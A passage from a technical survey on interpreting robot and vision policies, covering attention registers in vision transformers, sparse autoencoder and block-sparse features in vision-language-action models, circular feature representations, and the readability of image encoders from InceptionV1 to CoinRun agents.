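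To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. When they trained models with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. A method that locates objects from DINOv2's patch features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one standard test, although it did slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer that were consistently very active at outlier patches. They could move the outliers anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the highest activation of these "register neurons" to chosen patches and setting it to zero elsewhere. Moving the outliers into an added blank token gave an existing model a register without retraining. Silencing the neurons instead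 reduced classification accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the stored information. Researchers can find and control this mechanism even though it corresponds to nothing visible in the image.

Cleaner attention maps are not always more accurate, though. A vision transformer's summary token gathers information from the other tokens, and its attention is supposed to show which patches that information came from. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that in the larger DINOv2 models with registers, the summary depended mainly on the registers. For one image, the part that came from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full result, so the two were practically unrelated. That image's attention map looked clean but explained almost nothing about the output. In the smaller models, with 21 million and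 86 million parameters, the patches did account for the summary.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found outliers in small models too, including small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP. It also found patches that attract a lot of attention without having unusually long vectors. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the whole-image summary lay inside the box around the main object. The figure was 42.7% for one vision transformer and barely changed, to 41.5%, with registers. It was 68.4% for a convolutional network, so the mismatch between place and content depends partly on architecture.

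The registers need their own interpretation. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) tried to rebuild images from four registers alone. They recovered some colour and texture but little of the objects or their layout.

The same problem has turned up in a working robot policy. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) mapped the attention from action tokens to image patches in a policy based on π0.5. The same few patches received high attention in all three cameras and in every frame, whatever the robot was doing. Twelve of them received 31.9% of all the attention to images. The researchers traced this to a few grid positions whose learned position vectors were abnormally long. Adding registers made no difference at first, so they copied those vectors into the registers and gave the affected patches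 the average of their neighbours' vectors. Attention then followed the grippers and objects, such as a bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for. The researchers found the new maps useful for debugging but had no evidence that the change improved the robot's success rate. They also didn't test whether the highlighted patches determine the action, which is worth checking given Lappe and Giese's results.

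### Sensor readings

A joint angle has a name and a physical unit, and it means the same thing at every step, so it is a much better substitute for a word than a pixel is. It is also easy to vary while holding the other inputs fixed. But the angle of one joint seldom determines what the policy should do.

In this example with invented numbers, a knee is bent by 20 degrees at three moments of a step. Positive torque bends it further, and negative torque straightens it.

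| Moment | Knee angle θ | Knee speed ω | Foot | Torque needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg starts to swing forward | 20° | 200°/s | In the air | 20 |
| Leg prepares to land | 20° | −200°/s | In the air | −10 |
| Just after landing | 20° | 200°/s | On the ground | −40 |

Early in the swing, the knee has to bend further so that the foot clears the ground. Late in the swing, it has to straighten for landing. The angle is the same, but the two phases call for opposite actions. One formula covers both:

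τ = 15 + 0.075ω − 0.5θ

The slope of the torque with respect to the angle is −0.5 in both cases, so an attribution map would give the angle the same score at two moments when the policy does opposite things. A weighted sum of degrees and degrees per second distinguishes the two moments, and people have no ordinary word for that sum.

Just after landing, the knee has the same angle and speed as at the start of the swing but needs a strong torque in the opposite direction to hold up the body. No function of these two readings could distinguish the two moments. The policy also needs information about whether the foot is on the ground. Without a contact sensor, as in HalfCheetah, that information has to come from other readings or, if the policy has a memory, from earlier steps.

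Changing one reading can also produce a posture that the robot never takes. Larchenko and colleagues' robot has four torso joints, but the people recording demonstrations controlled them with only two inputs. One moved the torso along a fixed path from upright to bent over, and the other tilted it by adding an offset to the third joint. The fourth joint stayed at zero. All the torso commands in 211 million recorded frames fit this pattern, so the team replaced the four joint values with the two controls. These are also better units for an analyst, because changing either one gives a posture that occurs in the data.

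The token a transformer receives for a joint reading may not identify the joint. π0.5 divides the range of each reading into 256 bins and represents each bin by a token. Larchenko and colleagues point out that the left shoulder and the right wrist get the same vector when both readings fall into bin 120, so only their position in the sequence distinguishes them. The researchers added a learned vector for each joint to make the tokens distinct.

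### Events in time

People usually describe movement by events, such as reaching, grasping and letting go. An event combines many readings over a short period and can recur across tasks, much as a word recurs across sentences. The boundaries between events have to follow changes in behaviour rather than fixed intervals of time. In 2025, Larchenko's team divided each task into equal slices of time. When they later compared the slices with human annotations, only half of the frames in an average slice belonged to its most common step, and the slice boundaries were no closer to the annotated ones than random boundaries were.

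Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used events to choose which SAE features to test. They studied OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, in four steps:

1. They trained SAEs on the activations of individual tokens, recorded during 50 episodes per task.
2. They picked out key moments from the path of the gripper. An algorithm chose the fewest points for which straight lines between them stayed close to the real path, usually about four to seven per episode.
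3. They grouped the key moments of each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the episode, and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the episodes. These groups were the events.
4. They scored every active feature by how sharply it changed around the events.

For a key moment at step t, with z as the feature's activation, the score is

s = max(0, Σ_δ q(δ) z_{t+δ})

where δ runs from −5 to 5 and q is one of three shapes: a spike, a step up or a step down. Each shape sums to zero, so a feature with constant activity scores nothing. A vision-language model also labelled OpenVLA's events with phases such as contact and release, but the scores didn't use these labels.

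Jin and colleagues then set the top features to zero, one at a time, for whole episodes. They subtracted only each feature's own contribution and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE had failed to capture. This was necessary because replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction cut the success rate from 68.0% to 34.8% at the OpenVLA layer they used, even though the SAE explained 99.5% of the variance there.

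The table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, after removing one feature. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the movements. The table uses the layer with the largest effects for the backbone and the last layer tested for the other two.

| How the features were chosen | OpenVLA | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
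| Sharpest change at events | −19.2 | −2.7 | −81.2 |
| Most active near events | −4.2 | −2.2 | −96.4 |
| Most active overall | −4.5 | −2.8 | −96.4 |
| Random active features | +0.7 | −1.0 | −7.1 |

In OpenVLA, events clearly helped find the features that matter, and three features accounted for nearly all of the drop in performance. Events did not help in π0.5. Removing a single feature from its backbone had little effect, while removing almost any highly ranked feature from its action expert made the robot fail.

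Further controls make the OpenVLA result harder to interpret. Removing the features lowered success by 17.8 points on the task the event came from and by 17.3 points on a different task. If a feature represented one event in one task, removing it should have lowered success more on that task. The features may serve movements common to many tasks, such as grasping, or removing them may simply disrupt the policy as a whole.

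Jin and colleagues also compared SAE features with directions found by other methods, using changes of equal size and reducing the SAE feature's activation by 40% instead of removing it. In π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, to 79.5% with a direction from principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance) and to 89.0% with a random direction. In OpenVLA, none of the changes had a detectable effect at this strength. The comparison therefore can't show whether the large drop after complete removal depends on using SAE features.

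Retraining the SAEs from other seeds produced versions that shared at most two of their top five features, although removing the top features from π0.5's action expert still did great damage. The method also finds only events that bend the gripper's path, so it would miss an object slipping from the gripper during a steady movement. Some features that control movement don't stand out at events. When one feature from the random sample was amplified by half, π0.5 lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still completed the task in all 30 trials.

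Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Their events help researchers decide when to look and which features to test first, but a feature that changes during a grasp doesn't necessarily represent grasping.

### How the candidates compare

| Unit | Marks where information enters | Can be swapped | Has a shared meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text token | Yes | Usually gives a realistic alternative | Yes, though it depends on context |
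| Pixel | Yes | Rarely gives a realistic alternative | No |
| Image patch | Yes, but later layers may store unrelated information there | Only if the change fits the grid | Sometimes, in models that produce text |
| Sensor reading | Yes | Easily, but the posture may be unrealistic | Yes, but not for its role in a movement |
| Event | Only in time | Only by running a different episode | Yes |

Sensor readings record exactly what entered the network, and events group moments when the network should be doing similar things. A state-based policy in a simulator provides both, so the lack of words is less of a problem there than in a policy that receives only camera images.

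### Outputs without a vocabulary

The logit lens depends on a vocabulary. When a policy outputs six torques, applying its output layer to an earlier layer's activations gives only a guess at those torques, not the name of a concept.

OpenVLA has something like a vocabulary for actions. It writes each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. Each bin covers a small range of values, so two neighbouring bins mean almost the same movement, whereas "Paris" and "Rome" are different answers. Small errors can still add up. When Jin and colleagues replaced activations in OpenVLA's early and middle layers with SAE reconstructions, the policy typically output actions close to zero and then stayed stuck, because the robot's view no longer changed.

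For policies with continuous actions, Jiang and colleagues, in their study of robots that picked up the wrong object, built a substitute called an action lens. They applied the policy's own action readout to intermediate layers, once with the original instruction and once with a changed one, and measured the squared difference between the two predicted actions:

D = (1/d) ‖â_changed − â_original‖²

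In all four policies, a random sentence generally changed the predictions most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed them least. The lens shows how strongly an instruction affects the developing action, but not what the policy has understood. Jiang and colleagues caution that the intermediate readouts are not calibrated predictions of what the robot will do.

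An action may not be readable until late in the network. *PAIR* (2026) reports linear probes that read eight steps of a seven-dimensional action from a VLA's action tokens. Their accuracy rose through the layers, reaching an R² of 0.844 only after the last layer. If a lens applies the final readout to earlier layers and gives a poor result, the policy may not have computed the action yet, or it may represent the action in another form.

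Attention between action tokens can mislead in the same way as attention to patches. π0.5 produces a sequence of future actions at once, and the first and last of them receive a lot of attention. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) traces this to how the model encodes position. Removing the relevant position encoding reduced attention to the two ends to the level an even spread would give, at least in the earlier and middle stages of generating the actions.

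### Units supplied from outside

If the input has no natural units, researchers can supply them. A simulator stores the scene as a list of objects, so a researcher can move a cup or replace it with a bowl and then render a new image in which every pixel is consistent with the change. The two images form a proper counterfactual pair, and the researcher can compare the policy's activations on them. The edit is made in the simulator's list of objects, whereas with text the researcher swaps words directly in the model's input.

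Researchers can also make cruder edits to whole objects in the image. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports tests that replaced selected objects or parts of the robot with background. Hiding the target object lowered average success by 76 points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success by 69 points, so the model seems to depend heavily on seeing its own arm. Hiding a target is a less informative test than swapping it, though, because it leaves the policy with no visible object to pick up.

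Feature names can also come from outside the network. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes a method that starts with a fixed list of concepts recorded by the simulator. Some describe the present, such as "object grasped", and others the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". An SAE feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature fires, and the name has to pass the same test on new episodes. In OpenVLA, features kept their names even on a task that was not used in the naming process. The same method found no names for individual neurons, random directions or the features of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model. This is strong evidence that physical facts can be used to name features in a robot network, as words are in a language model.

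Like a set of probes, though, such a list covers only what its designers thought to include. The researchers had a language model explain OpenVLA's failures using the named features, and it identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 cases. They attribute this mainly to task stages missing from the list. A language model's vocabulary is much broader, and nobody has to write it for each new task.

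Text tokens have some of the same defects as patches. Language models often direct large amounts of attention to punctuation or to the marker that begins a text, whatever the passage is about. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that when such a model receives image patches, it largely ignores the outliers from the vision encoder and uses a different small set of patches for the same purpose. A token's position is therefore an unreliable guide to what it stores in both kinds of model. However, a researcher can read the words around a puzzling text token and make a guess, whereas someone studying a robot has to reconstruct the situation from recordings or a simulator.

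## Are continuous quantities stored as single directions?

Linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs all look for directions in activation space, so they rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits this hypothesis into the claims that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that the network's state is a sum of a few such features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. The weak version is hard to refute, yet dozens of papers use it to justify linear tools.

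Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues note that linear probes of the Othello transformer were only 62–75% accurate for black and white discs, but reached 99% for "mine" and "yours". In a robot's network, probe accuracy might likewise differ between a joint's angle and its distance from a target angle.

### An angle needs two dimensions

Let θ be a robot's heading. Headings of 1° and 359° are nearly the same, but on a line they would lie at opposite ends. A network can avoid this by storing the heading on a circle:

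h = r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

Here u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and r is the radius. Projecting onto u alone gives r cos θ, which is the same for headings of 60° and 300°, so no single direction identifies the heading.

The two directions together count as one feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A location may split into latitude and longitude, but a circle is irreducible because, for example, the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1.

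Suppose a network stores a heading θ as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. If headings are spread evenly from −180° to 180°, a linear probe trained to predict θ itself can reach an R² of at most 6/π², or about 0.61, even though the activations determine the heading exactly and separate probes for cos θ and sin θ would both score 1. A joint that turns through only 90° covers a nearly straight arc of the circle, and a probe for its angle scores 0.999. Most joint angles therefore cause little trouble. Quantities that wrap around, such as heading and the phase of a gait like the one Yasui and colleagues studied, are more difficult.

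Position doesn't wrap around, so a single direction could store it, but that would limit what the next layer can compute. A ReLU unit that reads one direction can respond to every position beyond some point, but it can't respond only to positions near, say, 40 centimetres. If the positions lie along a bent curve, one unit can respond to just a short stretch of them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that networks therefore store such quantities on curves in a few dimensions, rather than in one dimension or a separate dimension for each value.

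### How an SAE covers a circle

The activations of a standard SAE can't be negative, so two features can't cover a whole circle. Four can, if they point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and at most two of them are active at once. But the sparsity penalty rewards using more. With n evenly spaced features on a circle of radius 1, the smallest total activation that rebuilds every point exactly is, on average,

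tan(π/n) / (π/n)

For points on a unit circle, the feature activations sum to an average of 1.27 with 4 features, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. The arc on which each feature is active shrinks from 180° to 90° to 30°. Four features already reconstruct the circle perfectly, but the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by cutting the circle into narrower pieces.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of these three sizes on points from a circle and found this pattern, called tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of features. A researcher might correctly label one of these features "heading between 30° and 60°", but those boundaries come from the SAE, not the network.

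Tiling also makes steering harder. To turn a stored heading from 45° to 90°, a researcher has to lower some features and raise others in the right proportion. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out that changing just one feature pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it. They also found that real SAEs seldom tile neatly and instead have many redundant, overlapping features, some narrow and some broad.

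Researchers can try to regroup the SAE features afterwards. Engels and colleagues clustered features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for features that tend to fire together or tend not to, because similar directions alone don't always reveal a curve.

A common curved feature might also use up capacity that the SAE needs for rarer ones. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million distinct features in the data, because it used nearly all its other latents to tile a single curve. However, when they trained real SAEs on points whose radius varied as well as their angle, tiling stopped early. They don't know which case is closer to real networks.

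### Giving a feature more than one dimension

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, in which each feature is a small subspace, or block, instead of a direction. The simplest version processes an activation vector x as follows:

1. It multiplies x by an encoder matrix, adds a bias, and cuts the result into blocks z₁, z₂ and so on, each with b numbers.
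2. It computes the length ‖z_g‖ of every block, keeps the k longest blocks, and sets the others to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining block by that block's decoder matrix D_g and adds the results: x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g.

Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, because the second step fixes the number of active blocks. Numbers within a block can be negative, so two are enough to represent a circle. For the robot's heading, one block could hold z = (r cos θ, r sin θ), where the length r shows how strongly the feature is present and the angle θ gives the heading. With b = 1, the method becomes a kind of SAE.

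The axes within a block are arbitrary because rotating them leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore plot a block's outputs along their directions of greatest variance and look for a pattern. The block contains the curve but also many points the network never uses, so researchers still have to find the curve and work out what it represents.

Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data made by adding together known circles, spheres and other shapes. Blocks recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This was a favourable test because the data matched the method's assumptions. In the vision transformer DINOv3, blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. In an older image classifier, InceptionV1, one block covered every orientation of a curved line, while each neuron or SAE feature had covered only part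 of the range.

### Blocks in a robot model

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) applied the method to VLAs, mainly MolmoAct2. The researchers collected about 52 million activations from 45,344 robot episodes and kept every image, text and body-state token separate. Earlier SAE studies of VLAs had averaged tokens together or used far smaller samples. The researchers trained block-sparse featurizers with 21 active blocks of three numbers each, and SAEs with 63 active features, so both had 63 active numbers.

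One block in MolmoAct2 encodes the position of the robot's hand. Another block, which encodes proprioception, forms three loops that join at one end. Position along the loops follows the value of a reading, and other parts of the shape reflect which reading it is. In π0.5, a block varies with the hand's x, y and z coordinates during an episode. That model receives joint angles rather than hand coordinates, so it must have computed the position from those angles or from the images. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how many blocks are equally clear.

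For steering, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told the robot to pick up one of them. Patching in all the activations at one site from a run aimed at the other object redirected the predicted reach. They then searched for a small set of features that reproduced at least 75% of this shift, and tested the set on inputs not used in the search. With Δ as the change in the end of the predicted movement, the score was

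R = 100 × (Δ_steer · Δ_patch) / ‖Δ_patch‖²

so 100% means that the features moved the reach as far as full patching did. The table gives averages over 52 comparisons. The column of numbers counts three for each block and one for each SAE feature.

| What the edit changes | Method | Features | Numbers | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the robot looks for | Blocks | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% |
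| | SAE | 3.50 | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Where it sees the objects | Blocks | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6% |
| | SAE | 36.25 | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Where the arm should go | Blocks | 1.00 | 3.0 | 99.7% |
| | SAE | 1.00 | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer features for the first two edits, but the SAE needed fewer numbers for all three and recovered clearly more of the visual effect. A variant of the blocks, trained to preserve whatever most affects the robot's actions, did somewhat better on the visual edit (88.3%) and worse on the other two (78.9% and 83.9%).

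The near tie on the last edit is weak evidence about whether the network stores positions along a curve. That edit adds one fixed vector to move the reach from one end of the table to the other, and a single direction can do this however the network stores the positions in between. A stricter test would send the arm to many places across the table.

Blocks had a clearer advantage in full episodes. The researchers edited the noun in the instruction and left the edit in place while the robot worked. The robot put the substituted object in a basket in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks and 75.0% with SAE features. But the identity of an object isn't a continuous quantity, so this result is weak evidence about how angles or positions are stored.

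The study also used a block in π0.5 that responds when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers retrained the policy so that it did not learn from the roughly 1.4% of actions that this block flagged. The retrained policy still completed ordinary tasks, but when someone closed the gripper too early, it took at least four times as long to reopen it. The researchers compared the block with several other ways of selecting data but not with SAE features, so the benefit of using the block may not depend on it having three dimensions.

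### Language models have curves too

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models store numbers on a helix and use it to add. The helix described the numbers less well than a simple baseline in three of five other tasks, so it is probably only part of the representation.

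Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, and its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in these averages. Ten sparse features together cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. Replacing the count within those six dimensions changed where the model broke lines.

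Part of the computation also has a geometric explanation. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to the curve for the line's width, so that the two align when a particular number of characters remain. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store it along a single direction. A high probe score for a robot's position therefore doesn't show that the policy stores position along a single direction.

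A circular arrangement does not prove that a quantity is continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around its circle of weekdays from an early layer. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps encode the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. The weekdays therefore behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring.

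### A harder problem or the wrong tools?

Control networks should contain truly continuous curves, but the evidence is weaker than the plots suggest. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a network that makes a simulated fruit fly walk. Its internal commands formed a loop that followed the gait cycle, with walking speed along a separate straight axis. However, each plotted point combined 30 successive time steps. A signal that only rises and falls along one direction also traces a loop when plotted this way, so the network may not store the phase on a circle at any single moment. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (Rush, Jayaram and Humbert, 2023) found elliptical loops in the recurrent layers of a walking agent, separated along axes for speed. Loops are expected in any network whose inputs repeat.

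Some physical quantities may also be harder to edit than a circle suggests. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), units in the video model V-JEPA 2 formed a ring for the direction of a moving ball, but editing only the plane of that ring did not effectively change a probe's reading of the ball's direction. Steering along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80°, and getting it below 0.5° required editing all of the roughly 40 to 50 directions the researchers had found. A block of three numbers would miss most of those directions. Steering along a curve may still help. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that steering video models along the curved path of a camera movement gave more coherent results than steering in a straight line, judged by the nearest matching video features.

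Apart from this spread over many dimensions, the difficulty seems to come more from the tools than from control networks. Language models also use curves, and SAEs break those up too. Gurnee and colleagues note that studying a curve directly is straightforward when the variable is known and much harder when it isn't. This gives control networks an advantage, because a simulator can set a robot's heading to each degree in turn. The fly's gait loop would be a good test case. If the network uses the loop to time its steps, moving the activations a quarter of the way around it should make the legs skip a quarter of a stride.

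## How hard are the vision parts of a policy to read?

A robot that works from camera images has to turn pixels into objects and positions before it can choose a movement. Researchers have studied this step longest in image classifiers, and their early results suggested that vision networks would be hard to read.

### Mixed neurons in image classifiers

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reverse engineered parts of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One of the network's neurons detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and none of that layer's neurons detects cars as cleanly. This is an example of superposition, which makes the weights hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

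Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. They suggest this is because deeper layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. If the same holds for robot policies, the layers that represent objects will be harder to read than those that represent edges.

Language models have the same problem. Elhage and colleagues describe neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and a GPT-2 neuron that responds to commas in lists, words like "small" and some prepositions.

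Larger vision models were not easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Across 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

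The 80% accuracy depended on the choice of the two new images, which were the most extreme examples in the whole dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, so people had understood only what activates a unit most strongly.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units, so a network could fail this test and still be readable along the directions that SAEs search for.

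### What sparse autoencoders have changed

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers. The SAEs split some of these polysemantic neurons into clearer features and revealed curve detectors that no single neuron represents. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the approach to later layers.

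Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured the improvement in CLIP, a newer model trained to match images with text. Their monosemanticity score is high when the images that activate a neuron resemble one another. For images n and m, let a_n and a_m be the neuron's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let s_nm be the images' similarity according to a separate vision model. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by activation:

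score = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which would give any rarely active neuron a score near zero. The reported scores make sense only if they were calculated by dividing by the total weight instead.

Suppose a neuron responds fully to two koala photos whose similarity to each other is 0.9, responds at 0.2 to a photo of a truck that resembles neither, and does not respond to anything else. Its score is 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. If it also responded fully to the truck, the score would fall to 0.30.

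The best original neuron in each of the CLIP layers tested scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. But a wider SAE has more chances to produce one high-scoring feature. A better sign is that in the last layer, about 90% of the features in the SAE of equal width scored higher than the original neurons. Typical scores rose until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer, and then fell.

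People largely agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, 71 participants compared the 16 images that most activated each of two neurons and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases, ranging from 55.7% when the two scores were nearly equal to 93.5% when they were far apart. But this test, too, used only the most strongly activating images, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found that people do best with those.

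The clearer features don't capture everything in the activations. When allowed 20 active features per image, the SAE explained 66.8% of the variance in the activations. With only one, the features were clearer still, but they explained 31.3%. The 66.8% is close to the 70% that Ye and colleagues found in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, although the settings differ too much for a proper comparison. Pach and colleagues leave adapting their score to text for future work, so it can't yet be used to compare the clarity of image and text features.

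In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) checked SAE features against WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that places, for example, orcas and grey whales under "whale". For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all the image classes the feature responds to, then calculated the share of that category's classes the feature covers. In the vision transformer DINOv2, 479 SAE features covered more than 99% of a category, compared with 6 random directions and none of the original neurons. One late layer had features for whole groups such as whales, woodwind instruments and warships. But the SAEs had 491,520 features in total, so only about one in a thousand passed this strict test.

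Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the SAE features and on the encoder's own output. If the features capture general concepts, the classifiers should still work on unusual images. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
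| Deliberately difficult photos | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

The SAE features kept most of the useful information but lost some that mattered for artistic images. An SAE trained on ordinary photos might similarly miss features that a robot's encoder uses in an unfamiliar room.

### Borrowing labels from language

Naming a visual feature remains harder than finding one. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature that fires on pictures of dogs might represent dogs in general, one breed or something the dogs are doing. They therefore reuse the labels of a sparse autoencoder trained on text.

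They worked with models in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a single matrix, called the projector, converts these into inputs for a language model. Engineers normally train the projector only to help the language model produce the right text. Kravets and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

L = L_text + average over layers of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

Here e is the language model's activation at an image token. The second term is small when the text SAE can reconstruct that activation from features that already have labels. The encoder, the language model and the SAE stay fixed.

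To test the labels, the researchers took the three most active features at each layer and had another model judge whether at least one of their labels described something visible in the image. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about three times as high as with ordinary training.

They then edited the tokens that covered a particular object, for example to make the model describe a cat as a dog. A judge gave 2 points if the description changed correctly without invented details, 1 if it changed but included invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. Over 100 images, the average was 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing one. The best earlier methods, which edited SAE features in the vision encoder, scored 1.06 and 0.99. Without the extra loss term, the same edits on DINOv2 scored 0.22 and 0.06, so the improvement came from aligning the image tokens with the text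 features.

The encoder also made a large difference. With Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 and 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP's training rewards a good summary of the whole image but does little to keep each patch's content in place.

This is the strongest evidence that researchers can name visual features in words, but the method has two limits for robots. It retrains part of the model, so it produces a readable model instead of explaining the original. It also needs a language model with a labelled SAE. A VLA might meet that condition, but a policy trained from scratch on camera images has no text features for the method to use.

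### An encoder trained by reinforcement learning

CLIP and DINOv2 learned from huge collections of varied images, while a policy trained from scratch learns vision only from the images in its own task, and only as much as it needs to earn reward.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied such a policy for CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. The network has five convolutional layers and receives one small image at a time. It outputs an action and an estimate of the agent's chance of success.

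To find what influences that estimate, the researchers calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributes to it. Let A be the layer's activations and F the rest of the network, from that layer to the estimate. The contributions are

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The integral averages the slope of the estimate as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. The contributions add up exactly to F(A) − F(0), so each one is a share of the estimate. The researchers then grouped channels that contributed in similar ways.

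In the third convolutional layer, the groups corresponded to coins, saws, enemies moving left and other objects. Most groups consisted of little more than one channel, so this layer was far easier to read than the deep layers of InceptionV1. Some features still had two meanings. One responded both to coins and to a square in the top left corner that shows the agent's speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the two meanings don't interfere.

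Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation by editing the weights so that later layers could no longer receive the saw feature. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to saws, up from 0.37%, while its losses to enemies barely changed. The original agent lost 32.20% of levels to saws when they were made invisible, so the edit had only about 39% of the effect of making saws invisible. Repeating the procedure never raised this much above 50% without damaging other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

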